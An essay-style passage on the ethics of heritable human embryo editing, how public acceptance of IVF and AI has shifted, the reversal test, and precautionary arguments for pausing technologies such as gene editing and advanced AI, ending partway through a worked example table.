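Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia introduced one of two mutations into newly fertilised eggs, either in PCSK9, which regulates cholesterol, or in HBG, which affects the fetal form of haemoglobin. Egli chose these genes because researchers had already studied them closely in somatic editing. Niakan's team at Cambridge found that the gene NANOG helps to establish the first cells that go on to form the fetus and the placenta. Neither team was trying to repair an inherited disease.

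Both studies found that base editing made serious chromosome damage less likely. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in either study, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought editing human embryos was "a non-starter". She now thought it might one day be possible to treat IVF embryos this way.

The teams also ran into two older problems. Some embryos were mosaic, meaning the edit had taken effect in only some of their cells. This can happen when the editing tool acts after the fertilised egg has begun to divide. Some embryos also had unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA.

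The 2020 commission's standards would rule out a pregnancy on this evidence. The commission wanted researchers to produce embryos with no sign of mosaicism and no more new mutations than unedited embryos have. A clinic can't be sure of choosing only properly edited embryos, because it can remove and test only a few cells from each, and the others might be different.

Scientists may also eventually avoid mosaicism by editing stem cells in a dish, checking them, and growing eggs or sperm from the correctly edited ones. Every cell of the resulting embryo would then carry the change. The 2020 commission described this possibility, but nobody could yet make human eggs or sperm that way for clinical use.

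### The companies

Investors were interested before these results appeared. The three start-ups in the 2025 reports were Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, according to Undark. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. Cathy Tie, one of its founders, blamed "co-founder conflict" and started Origin Genomics.

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent years editing embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark he had seen no sign of anyone trying to bring the work to clinics until several companies appeared in 2025. He wondered whether they knew something that academic scientists did not. The companies may just have found willing investors, since a start-up can raise money years before it has a product.

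Some interest in heritable editing goes well beyond disease. About 100 people attended the 2025 meeting in Berkeley, and Undark reported open interest there in engineering smarter and stronger children. This does not establish what each company intends, but it makes it harder to treat enhancement as a fear only critics raise.

### The case for going ahead

A few couples cannot have a healthy child who is genetically theirs. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, for example, neither has a working copy of the gene to pass on. Every embryo will have the disease, so they can't use embryo testing to choose an unaffected one.

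For other couples, testing could find an unaffected embryo but often doesn't. Suppose a couple has four usable embryos. If both parents are healthy carriers of a disease that requires two faulty copies of a gene, each embryo has a three-in-four chance of being unaffected, and the chance that all four have the disease is about 0.4 per cent. If one faulty copy is enough to cause the disease and each parent has one, each embryo has only a one-in-four chance of being unaffected, and the chance that all four have the disease is about 32 per cent.

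Supporters can also point to the limits of somatic treatment. A drug has to reach the right organs after they have formed, and some treatments cost millions of dollars. An edit to a single-celled embryo could reach every cell. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated that such an edit might cost only a few thousand dollars, though that almost certainly excludes the cost of monitoring the child and later generations for decades. A successful edit could also spare the child's descendants the disease.

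Another reason the 2017 committee gave is that some parents who object to discarding affected embryos or ending an affected pregnancy might find editing more acceptable. But clinics would still have to reject embryos in which the edit had gone wrong, which weakens this argument.

This is a good case for embryo editing in a small number of families, but it does not support offering it to everyone who uses IVF. With so few eligible couples, a company would also struggle to recover its costs without finding other customers.

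### The case for waiting

Opponents first argue that there is no medical need for heritable editing. David Barrett, who heads the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, said there was "no compelling" need. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) also give lack of need as a reason to wait at least ten years. Tim Hunt runs the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine.

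Whether they are right depends on how much weight to give parents' wish for a genetic child. A couple whose embryos will all have cystic fibrosis could use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt. If only the child's health matters, these are reasonable alternatives. The 2020 commission counted alternatives only if the child would be genetically related to both parents. People who have had children without difficulty should be slow to call this wish trivial, but it is a wish to become a parent in a particular way, and the edit would not treat an existing patient. An attempt to save a dying baby can justify more risk to the child than this wish can.

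Safety is a harder problem in heritable editing than in somatic editing because of mosaicism, in which only some of the embryo's cells carry the edit. The unedited cells could leave the child with the disease the parents were trying to prevent. Laurie Zoloth also told Hunt that nobody can test a pregnancy without "an actual pregnancy and a child". Experiments on animals and laboratory embryos can reduce the uncertainty, but the first real test would still be on children.

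Those children's inability to consent cannot by itself rule out heritable editing, because parents consent for young children all the time and no one consents to being conceived. It is a stronger objection to the long-term studies that would make editing safer. Researchers would want to examine the children for life and then examine their descendants, any of whom could refuse. The 2017 committee wanted multigenerational follow-up that respected people's autonomy, but if enough people refused, researchers might never learn whether the edit had done harm.

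The last worry is eugenics. Zhang feared that parents would feel pressure to edit their children because other parents were doing it. The 2020 commission thought scientists did not know enough to consider using embryo editing for enhancement. Designer babies are therefore not an immediate prospect, but their opponents have a reason to act early, because clinics could learn to edit embryos to prevent serious diseases and later use the same skills for other purposes.

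People can accept these reasons for waiting without opposing the research. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, supports laboratory studies like Egli's but wants a temporary moratorium on using the results to make babies. Egli had suggested that scientists should supply the data and leave the discussion to others, but Knoepfler thinks scientists should be deeply involved in it.

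### Ethics or technical difficulty?

CRISPR was the first real test of the line against heritable editing, and He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins less than four years after the first CRISPR experiment on human embryos. This suggests that the line had held for so long mostly because nobody knew how to make heritable edits in humans.

However, technical difficulty did not stop He Jiankui, who used the method even though it was unsafe. Other laboratories could also edit embryos, but their researchers generally stopped before pregnancy. Safety risks deter only people who think it wrong to risk a child's health for an experiment, or who fear punishment from others who think so. The safety objection is therefore an ethical one, though it is the one that better technology can answer.

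It is harder to judge whether the line would hold if heritable editing were shown to be perfectly safe. The national prohibitions and the Oviedo Convention would still apply, and opponents of eugenics would have no reason to change their minds. But the clearest objection in many of the expert statements would be gone, and families with severe inherited diseases could argue that only the law prevented them from having a healthy child. A legislature could make an exception for them while keeping its wider ban, as Britain did for mitochondrial donation.

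Legislators have not yet had to refuse a procedure that most scientists consider safe. If Tie's laboratory results convince most scientists that embryo editing is safe, members of Congress who want to keep the restriction will need to explain what else is wrong with the procedure, which American law has not so far required them to do.

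## If people come to accept a technology, were the early objections wrong?

People don't always drop their objections to a new technology, and when they do, it may not be because anyone has answered them. Supporters of a controversial technology often point to IVF, which alarmed many people in the 1970s and now seems ordinary. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* compares it with gene editing. The comparison implies that today's objections will fade too, and so don't need to be taken very seriously.

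### What people thought of IVF

In 1969 a majority of Americans told the Harris poll that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Louise Brown was born on 25 July 1978, and from 4 to 7 August Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults by telephone. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 93 per cent had heard of the birth. Asked whether they opposed IVF as "not natural" or favoured it because it would let otherwise childless couples have a child, 60 per cent were in favour and 28 per cent opposed. Fifty-three per cent said they would use IVF themselves if they wanted a child and could not have one otherwise.

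Opinion probably shifted less than these two polls suggest. Harris mentioned God in its question, while Gallup gave supporters a sympathetic reason and opponents only one, naturalness, so someone who feared for the child's health had no answer that fitted. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday, Louise* argues that defenders of cloning and designer babies have exaggerated the early hostility to IVF. The group campaigns against heritable editing and so has a motive for saying this, but the Gallup figures support it on public opinion after the birth.

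When Gallup first included IVF in its annual survey of moral values, in May 2024, 82 per cent of Americans called it morally acceptable and 10 per cent called it wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. The question differs from the 1978 one, so the 22-point rise is only a rough guide. Repeated Australian polls give a better measure of change. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001. Familiarity seems to have increased acceptance, but most people already approved of IVF when it was new.

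### AI: more use and more concern

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Its June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The first three columns of figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the last comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

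| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Have used ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and has changed little since. Over the next three years the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled, though Pew changed the wording of its question about ChatGPT use in 2026.

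Young adults have become more familiar with AI and more worried about it. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited, up 24 points from 2021. Gallup (2026) found that 47 per cent of adults aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27 per cent two years earlier. Yet adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

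In February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults, about half of whom used chatbots. Thirty per cent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 per cent said they hurt it. But 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16 per cent expected it to be good. These answers are consistent, because an office worker can find a chatbot useful and still worry about what will happen to her job when all offices use them.

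None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they can't show that using AI makes anyone more worried. But they do count against the confident prediction that people come to approve of a technology by using it. AI may differ from IVF because couples have to seek out IVF, while AI also reaches people who never asked for it. For example, sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results.

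Heritable editing can't yet provide a third comparison because almost nobody has experience of it. A survey would measure people's expectations of the technique rather than how familiarity affects their opinions. The answers would also depend on whether the pollster described preventing a fatal disease or raising a child's intelligence.

### Why acceptance grows

People may come to accept a technology because the harms that objectors feared did not occur, because it became familiar, because users and sellers gained a stake in it, or because it changed the standards by which people judge it. More than one of these can be true at once, but only the first shows that the objectors were wrong.

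Finding out whether the harms occurred means checking each early objection separately. In 1978 some doctors doubted that IVF could produce a normal baby, because it involved so much handling of cells. By 2003 more than a million IVF babies had been born, which answered that doubt, though it doesn't exclude smaller risks to health. Another objection was that IVF is unnatural. That hasn't changed since 1978, so people who dropped the objection must have decided that being unnatural didn't matter, or mattered less than having a child.

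Opponents who feared that clinics would destroy embryos were right. *IVF acceptable only because public isn't aware of human price tag*, from the British anti-abortion group SPUC, argues that Americans approve of IVF only because they don't know that this happens. In Gallup's 2024 survey, 43 per cent called destroying IVF embryos morally wrong, so at least a quarter of respondents must have accepted IVF while condemning something clinics routinely do. Some of them may approve of IVF only when no embryos are destroyed, and others may never have connected the two. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that four in ten adults neither favoured nor opposed a law against destroying the embryos. Ignorance may therefore explain part of the approval, but these polls can't show how much.

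If people accept a technology out of habit, approval should rise with exposure even when they learn nothing new. Habit cannot explain why a majority of Americans approved of IVF in 1978, when Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was less than two weeks old. It may explain part of the later rise in approval in Australia, but Australians were also seeing healthy IVF children by then. A pollster could separate the effect of habit from the effect of evidence that IVF was safe only by comparing people who had seen a lot of IVF with people who had just heard that it was safe.

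If people accept a technology because they have a stake in it, support should be concentrated among those who use it or sell it. In August 1978 almost no American had used or sold IVF, but the 53 per cent who said they would use it stood to gain from its becoming available. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) cites an earlier Pew study in which 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect, against 17 per cent of the public. This gap fits the explanation, but experts also know more about AI, and people who expect good things from it are more likely to work on it. A fairer test would compare equally knowledgeable people who do and don't earn their living from AI.

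### When a technology changes the standard

The fourth explanation is the hardest to test. If a technology changes what people value, the people who judge it afterwards use standards it helped to form. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra has written about how technology and morality change each other.

Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display, provoked arguments about privacy. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2018) examined online discussions of Glass to see how people gave privacy new meanings. Someone who had thought of privacy as being left alone at home might, for instance, start to think of it as not being filmed in a café. Asking whether Glass violates privacy would then be too simple, because the device is also changing what people mean by the word.

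One way to test whether the standard has changed is to imagine showing an early objector today's facts. If she would still object but most people now would not, the standard has changed. By this test, the standard for IVF has probably changed. In 1978 Gallup offered "not natural" as the reason to object, but in 2024 it asked about destroying embryos. A pollster's choice of question is weak evidence, but it suggests which objection Gallup thought worth asking about.

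It is harder to show that IVF caused the change. The American bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1972 that new ways of making babies would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to marriage. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), he complained that nobody could say this any more without giving offence. He mentioned that people had got used to IVF, but he put more blame on the contraceptive pill, divorce, feminism and the gay rights movement.

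A changed standard may also be a better one. Many people would say that a society that no longer shames single mothers or gay couples can judge IVF better than the society of 1972 could, but Kass would say that it has forgotten something important about the family. We can't settle this disagreement with an opinion poll, because its respondents have already taken a side.

### Is revulsion evidence?

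Kass first published his essay in 1997, after scientists in Scotland had cloned Dolly the sheep, and he wanted to ban human cloning. He admitted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though "not always for the better". But he thought that in crucial cases, repugnance expresses a wisdom people cannot fully put into words.

Kass's best example is incest between a father and his adult daughter, with her consent. Few people can give a reason that matches the horror they feel. The risk of genetic disease doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, yet people don't conclude that their horror is a mistake. Kass inferred that widespread revulsion is at least preliminary evidence that something is wrong, and that anyone who calls it timidity or superstition has the burden of proof.

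Every moral argument eventually depends on some judgement that nobody can prove, and the judgement that cruelty is wrong is no worse for being partly a feeling. The bioethics news site BioEdge summarises a common reply, that policy should rest on reason and not on evolved disgust, but this reply dismisses objections based on feeling too quickly.

Kass's view is harder to defend when revulsion fades. If widespread revulsion is evidence against a practice, its disappearance should be evidence for the practice, unless something has corrupted people's judgement. Kass thought that films, jokes and newer methods of reproduction had corrupted it and "softened up" the public to cloning. He may be right, but a defender of cloning could equally say that horror films had frightened the public in the first place. People need some reason other than the feeling itself to choose between these accounts.

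Kass also argued that the first attempts would be experiments on a child who could not consent, that a clone would grow up being compared with the person copied, and that parents would be manufacturing a child to a design. People can assess these arguments whether or not cloning disgusts them, and the arguments would be just as good or bad if everyone got used to cloning.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that much opposition to human enhancement comes from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. Their main example is a medically safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. The test has four steps:

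1. Someone judges that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would also be bad. Most people will say yes.
3. Point out that the person is now claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Out of all the possible levels, this would be a surprising coincidence.
4. Ask for a reason to believe it. If the person has none, bias is a likely explanation.

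A person can pass the test by giving a good reason. She might argue that evolution has already found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. She might also argue that the disruption of changing would outweigh the benefit, or that the risks outweigh the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord accept such an argument about height, since buildings and clothes fit people of the present size and being four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit. However, they reject these defences for intelligence.

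Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test to deal with the costs and risks of change. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and most people would want to take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this. If the higher level of intelligence is acceptable then, they argue, it should also have been acceptable to reach it without the poison.

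This is a strong argument against someone who has only a vague feeling that the present level of intelligence is right, but it is less useful against other objections. Bostrom and Ord assume that the enhancement is safe, which is one of the main points in dispute over heritable editing. They consider only consequences, and admit that the test cannot fully deal with claims that an act is wrong in itself. Clarke (2016) argues that there is another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought.

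The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down, and cloning a child has no opposite. A friend did suggest a different reversal to Kass, asking whether he would have to defend asexual reproduction as natural if humans had always reproduced that way and someone then invented sex. Kass answered that human life could never have existed without sexual reproduction. This avoids the question, which was whether he valued sexual reproduction for its own merits or because it was what people already had. A person can answer that even about an impossible world.

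In the February 2026 survey, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 2 per cent said too slowly, and 19 per cent said the pace was about right. Most of the critics pass the reversal test easily, because they seem to want a slower pace, not the present one. The 19 per cent are the ones who need to explain their view. They may argue that going slower would delay medical discoveries and going faster would leave no time to fix mistakes, but they also need some reason to think that competing companies have arrived at the right speed.

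### The bias changes sides

Bostrom and Ord describe a study of electricity customers in California that shows how the same bias can lead people to opposite conclusions. One group had much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price, including the service each already had. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent kept theirs and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent kept theirs and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

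Some customers may have had good reasons, such as having already bought equipment to cope with power cuts. But if bias explains much of the result, later approval of a technology doesn't prove its merits, because the bias that made people too suspicious at first can later make them too forgiving. Before they adopt the technology, they notice what they might lose by changing, and once it is part of the status quo, they notice what they would lose by giving it up.

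The timing of a poll therefore affects how strong it is as evidence. Sixty per cent of Americans approved of IVF in 1978, when any bias towards the familiar would have worked against it. In that respect the figure is better evidence for IVF than the 82 per cent of 2024, although the 1978 wording was more favourable and the news of a healthy baby was recent. Concern about AI has persisted while the technology became part of daily life, but status quo bias may still be adding to it, because Pew asked about *increased* use, which is still a change.

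*Glass Half Empty*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, uses the history of Google Glass to argue that privacy law should lag behind technology. Earlier inventions such as writing, cameras and email also made it easier to record and remember things, and people adapted. The essay attributes part of the resistance to Glass to bias. It has a point about hasty laws, but if legislators wait until people have adapted, the bias will favour the technology and companies will have a business to defend.

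A simple way to correct for the later bias is to ask whether people would introduce the technology today if they did not already have it but knew what they know now. Leaded petrol fails this test. Most people would probably still introduce IVF, though some who accept it now might want clinics to create fewer spare embryos.

### What later acceptance can prove

Public acceptance can refute one kind of objection, a prediction about people's attitudes. Polls refute any 1978 prediction that the public would never tolerate IVF. Refuting a prediction that IVF would physically harm the children born through it requires evidence about their health, and public approval is at best a sign that people have noticed the children are healthy. People can also accept a harmful technology. Drivers, for example, bought leaded petrol for decades while it damaged their children's brains.

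Whether an act wrongs someone doesn't depend on how many people object to it. If an embryo has the moral standing of a person, the popularity of IVF has only increased the number of victims. If it doesn't, the objection was already mistaken in 1978, when more people held it. Only 63 per cent of weekly churchgoers approved of IVF in the 2024 survey, according to Illinois Baptist, so some of the people who take the embryo's moral standing most seriously remain unconvinced after 46 years.

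Early objectors may also have helped make a technology acceptable. Britain's Parliament adopted licensing rules and a 14-day limit on embryo research while many members were hostile to that research, so people who now approve of IVF there approve of a regulated version. Their approval doesn't show that the objectors should have kept quiet, or that IVF without limits would have been equally welcome.

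The prediction that people will get used to gene editing or AI may be correct, but it doesn't show that they should. A critic who fears a measurable harm, in turn, should be able to say in advance what evidence would show that she was wrong. If she thinks the technology is wrong whatever its effects, no such evidence exists, and she has to explain why other people should share her view.

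## When do ethical reasons justify holding a capability back?

People who want to hold a capability back usually give at least one of four reasons: it might do serious, irreversible harm, it might endanger people who have not agreed to the risk, it might benefit some people at others' expense, or using it might be wrong regardless of the consequences. These reasons support different policies. Fear of an accident supports a pause until someone finds a way to prevent it, while the belief that an act is wrong in itself supports a ban, because safety research would not resolve that objection.

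### Harm that nobody can undo

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology needed a new ethics. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that earlier moral thinkers had taken the human condition as fixed and assumed that people's actions had a short reach. Neither assumption holds when people can edit an embryo. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas proposed that when predictions conflict, the prediction of harm should take priority over the prediction of benefit. He called this way of thinking a "heuristic of fear".

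If people hold back a technology that turns out to be safe, they lose some years of its benefits, but going ahead with a harmful one could destroy something permanently. Jonas was thinking above all of humanity as a whole. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his principle that nobody may ever gamble with humanity's existence or essence.

John Harris and Søren Holm objected that people who always discount good news will end up with distorted beliefs and may do more harm than good, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. This is a fair objection to a rule about what to believe, but a regulator can treat a chemical as dangerous without believing that it is. Toxicologists routinely take a dose that seemed acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set a limit for people. They use the limit to protect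 people until better data are available, without treating it as a measurement. Jonas's rule is easier to defend as a safety margin of this kind.

It is less clear which gambles the rule covers. Extinction would plainly end humanity's existence, but people disagree about what humanity's essence is, and a supporter of genetic enhancement might say it includes improving ourselves. The rule also offers little guidance on a single edited pregnancy, which endangers one child and that child's descendants.

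### People who have not agreed to the risk

Unlike a patient who joins a gene-therapy trial, a child born from an edited embryo has not accepted the risks of the editing. Similarly, most of the people whom a dangerous AI system could harm have no say in whether a company builds it.

We can't require consent from everyone we put at risk, because then nobody could drive past a pedestrian. Pedestrians put up with the danger because they benefit from roads too, the law limits speed, insurers compensate victims, and voters can change the rules. But people who haven't been born can't vote or sue, so anyone who exposes them to a risk owes them other protection, such as keeping the risk low and making sure the people who bear it are also the ones who benefit. By this standard, a genetic edit that spares a child cystic fibrosis is easier to justify than one that adds a few centimetres to her height.

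Heritable editing also raises the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple would have a child only if a clinic could edit out a disease, and the edit leaves the child with a mild heart defect. Without the edit, she would never have been born, so it is hard to say that she is worse off. Most people would still think a clinic that took needless risks had behaved badly, but they would have to explain why without claiming that it left the child worse off.

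A pause also affects people without their consent, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which would favour caution. But a government that forbids a treatment does more than fail to help, because it stops a willing doctor from treating a willing patient.

### Who gains and who loses

Investors in an embryo-editing company could make large profits from a procedure whose mistakes a child would have to live with. A new treatment may also be available only to people who can afford it.

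Unequal access alone is rarely a good reason to pause. Withholding a cure because some people can't afford it would harm those who could have had it without helping the rest, and a government could subsidise it instead. The argument is stronger when a benefit to one person puts others at a disadvantage. For example, if some parents pay for a genetic edit to make their children taller and give them an advantage, other children fall behind. If the state then pays for every child to have the edit, no child gains an advantage, but all of them are exposed to its risks.

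A pause may also burden some people unfairly. In *Precaution and fairness*, Stabell and Steel (2018) note that philosophers have written relatively little about who should pay for precautions, and propose sharing the costs according to desert, rights and ability to pay. For example, a government that delays a therapy for everyone's safety could pay for the best existing treatment for the patients who are waiting.

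### Acts that are wrong whatever their results

Someone can do wrong without causing harm. A nurse who secretly reads a patient's diary and never mentions it has still wronged the patient. Some people think it is wrong to destroy embryos or design children, even if every family is happy with the result. Someone might also think that no machine should decide a prison sentence, however accurate its judgements.

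Legislators sometimes act on reasons like these. Most countries forbid people to sell a kidney even when buyer and seller agree, though fear of exploitation is another reason for that law. Supporters of such a law still have to persuade people who don't share their religion or philosophy.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before the harm is proven. Weak versions only reject uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. According to the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

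The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, sets out four versions that his colleague Richard Stewart had distinguished, from weakest to strongest:

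1. Uncertainty about a risk of substantial harm should not rule out regulation.
2. Regulators should keep an activity some way below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
3. People whose activity might do substantial harm should have to use the best available technology, unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.
4. Regulators should prohibit such an activity unless its supporters can show that there is no appreciable risk.

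Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, since sensible people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. A weak version can't justify a pause by itself, because people still have to show that the benefits of that particular pause outweigh its drawbacks.

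### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting. A regulator who demands years of tests on a new drug protects patients from a bad drug, but if the drug is good, some people will die waiting for it. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Genetically modified "golden rice" might have unknown ecological effects, but banning it might lead to deaths in poor countries. In each case the precaution may also endanger lives, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids the precaution too.

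Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle guides them because they notice only some of the risks. For example, they feel losses more keenly than equal gains, which is one source of the status quo bias that the reversal test is meant to expose.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong precautionary principle as a way to shift the burden of proof to companies, so that they have to research the risks of their own products. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a company would have to meet only a set standard of proof, not demonstrate absolute safety. If the law instead treats every product as safe until somebody proves otherwise, a company may prefer not to look for harm.

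This is a good reason to shift the burden, but shifting it doesn't guarantee honest research. The lead industry paid for decades of studies that found its own additive harmless, so someone independent has to judge the evidence. The burden can also be impossible to meet. Nobody can fully test embryo editing without starting a pregnancy, so a strict enough standard of proof would amount to a ban.

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein more directly. He requires regulators to reject any precaution that the same version of the principle would forbid, and to choose the cheapest of those that remain. If coal's dangers are as serious and as well supported by evidence as those of nuclear power, a version that calls for replacing nuclear plants with coal would also forbid the coal. Regulators then have to find a different precaution or require stronger evidence before acting. This removes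 the paralysis, but only because regulators have to compare the risks on both sides, which is largely what Sunstein wanted them to do.

### Gardiner's conditions for guarding against the worst case

Maximin is a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can be much too cautious. If one option will bring 7 or 6 units of benefit and another 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

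1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The dangers are realistic, so a merely imaginable catastrophe does not count.

The cautious option must also be acceptable itself. This condition answers much of Sunstein's objection. If banning a drug would lead to intolerable deaths, the ban is not a safe option, so the rule does not apply to it.

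The possibility that people will lose control of AI meets most of these conditions. The outcome would be intolerable, estimates of its probability depend heavily on judgement, and leading researchers take it seriously. It is less clear that it meets the second condition, because a healthy, comfortable person may care little about what superintelligence could add to her life, but someone dying of cancer may care about it more than almost anything. Heritable editing in a few families fits the conditions less well, because its worst outcome is a gravely ill child, a risk parents already take when they conceive naturally.

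*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a few different practices from navigation match our judgements about caution better than Gardiner's rule does. That may be right, but someone who wants to stop other people's work should still give them a reason, and Gardiner's conditions provide one that opponents can check.

### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that anyone who wants to delay superintelligence has to take these deaths into account, because it might cure disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

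He begins with a simple calculation in which people have 40 years left to live on average, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success would give people 60 years instead, the limit falls to about 33 per cent.

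Few people would accept anything like the higher figure of 97 per cent. Bostrom observes that hardly anyone would toss a coin that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, and his later models allow for this. He also counts only the interests of people alive now, so his calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations. Häggström's *Full speed ahead*, a critical reply, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Such risks are far below 97 per cent but still higher than most people would accept from an aircraft.

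In Bostrom's models of when to launch, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety research advances at a moderate pace. It is short when research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting gains little. But if the initial risk is extremely high and research achieves nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

The harm from delay depends on the technology. A pause in somatic editing would hurt patients who are already ill, while a pause in heritable editing would mainly affect people who hope to have children. A pause in training more powerful AI models would result in deaths only if those models would have led to cures, and nobody knows how soon that would happen.

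### Freedom of research and reproduction

Some people object to a pause even if it saves lives, because it stops others from doing what they are entitled to do. Couples normally decide whether to have children without asking anyone's permission. Governments that interfered have a terrible record, which includes forcibly sterilising people whom officials judged unfit. Scientists can likewise argue that a free society doesn't forbid research because someone dislikes what it might find.

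Freedom of research and parents' reproductive freedom are strongest where nobody else bears the consequences. Freedom of research protects a chemist who studies a poison, but it doesn't allow her to test it on people without their consent. Editing an embryo is partly a decision about another person's body, so the parents' freedom can't settle the matter alone. Similarly, a company that trains a dangerous AI model is doing more than exploring an idea. Anyone who wants to restrict an activity must still show, at least, that a narrower restriction would not be enough.

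### Less careful hands

Careful people are more likely than careless ones to obey a pause, so if others carry on, the work may get less scrutiny than before. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive AI development underground or towards less scrupulous groups and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could move development into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and more dangerous.

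Bostrom also worries about a pause's later effects. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another when they need it, and a pause that its supporters called brief could become permanent. He gives no probabilities for any of these risks, so his list is best read as a set of problems that a pause has to avoid. Competition between developers makes some of these problems worse, but a pause that covers the main competitors would avoid others.

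### The record of predictions

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in 1974 are not known to have prevented any accident, but people who warned about leaded petrol were right. Sunstein cites cases, including asbestos, in which governments reacted too slowly. These examples don't show how often warnings are right, because critics and defenders of caution each remember the cases that support their view, and nobody has a complete list of false alarms and disasters.

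Jonas argued that it is unjust to laugh at alarmists when things turn out well, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." His argument holds only if somebody acted on the warning and the action helped. If everyone ignored it and nothing happened, the prediction was probably wrong or exaggerated.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 units, and a pause would let researchers cut the chance to 6 per cent. The pause would reduce the expected loss by 4 units, from 10 to 6. If each year of delay causes a loss of 1 unit, the pause prevents more loss than it causes as long as the researchers finish in less than four years. The table changes one number at a time.

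| What changes | Expected saving | Pause breaks even at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 units | 4 years |
| The loss would be 50 units | 2 units | 2 years |
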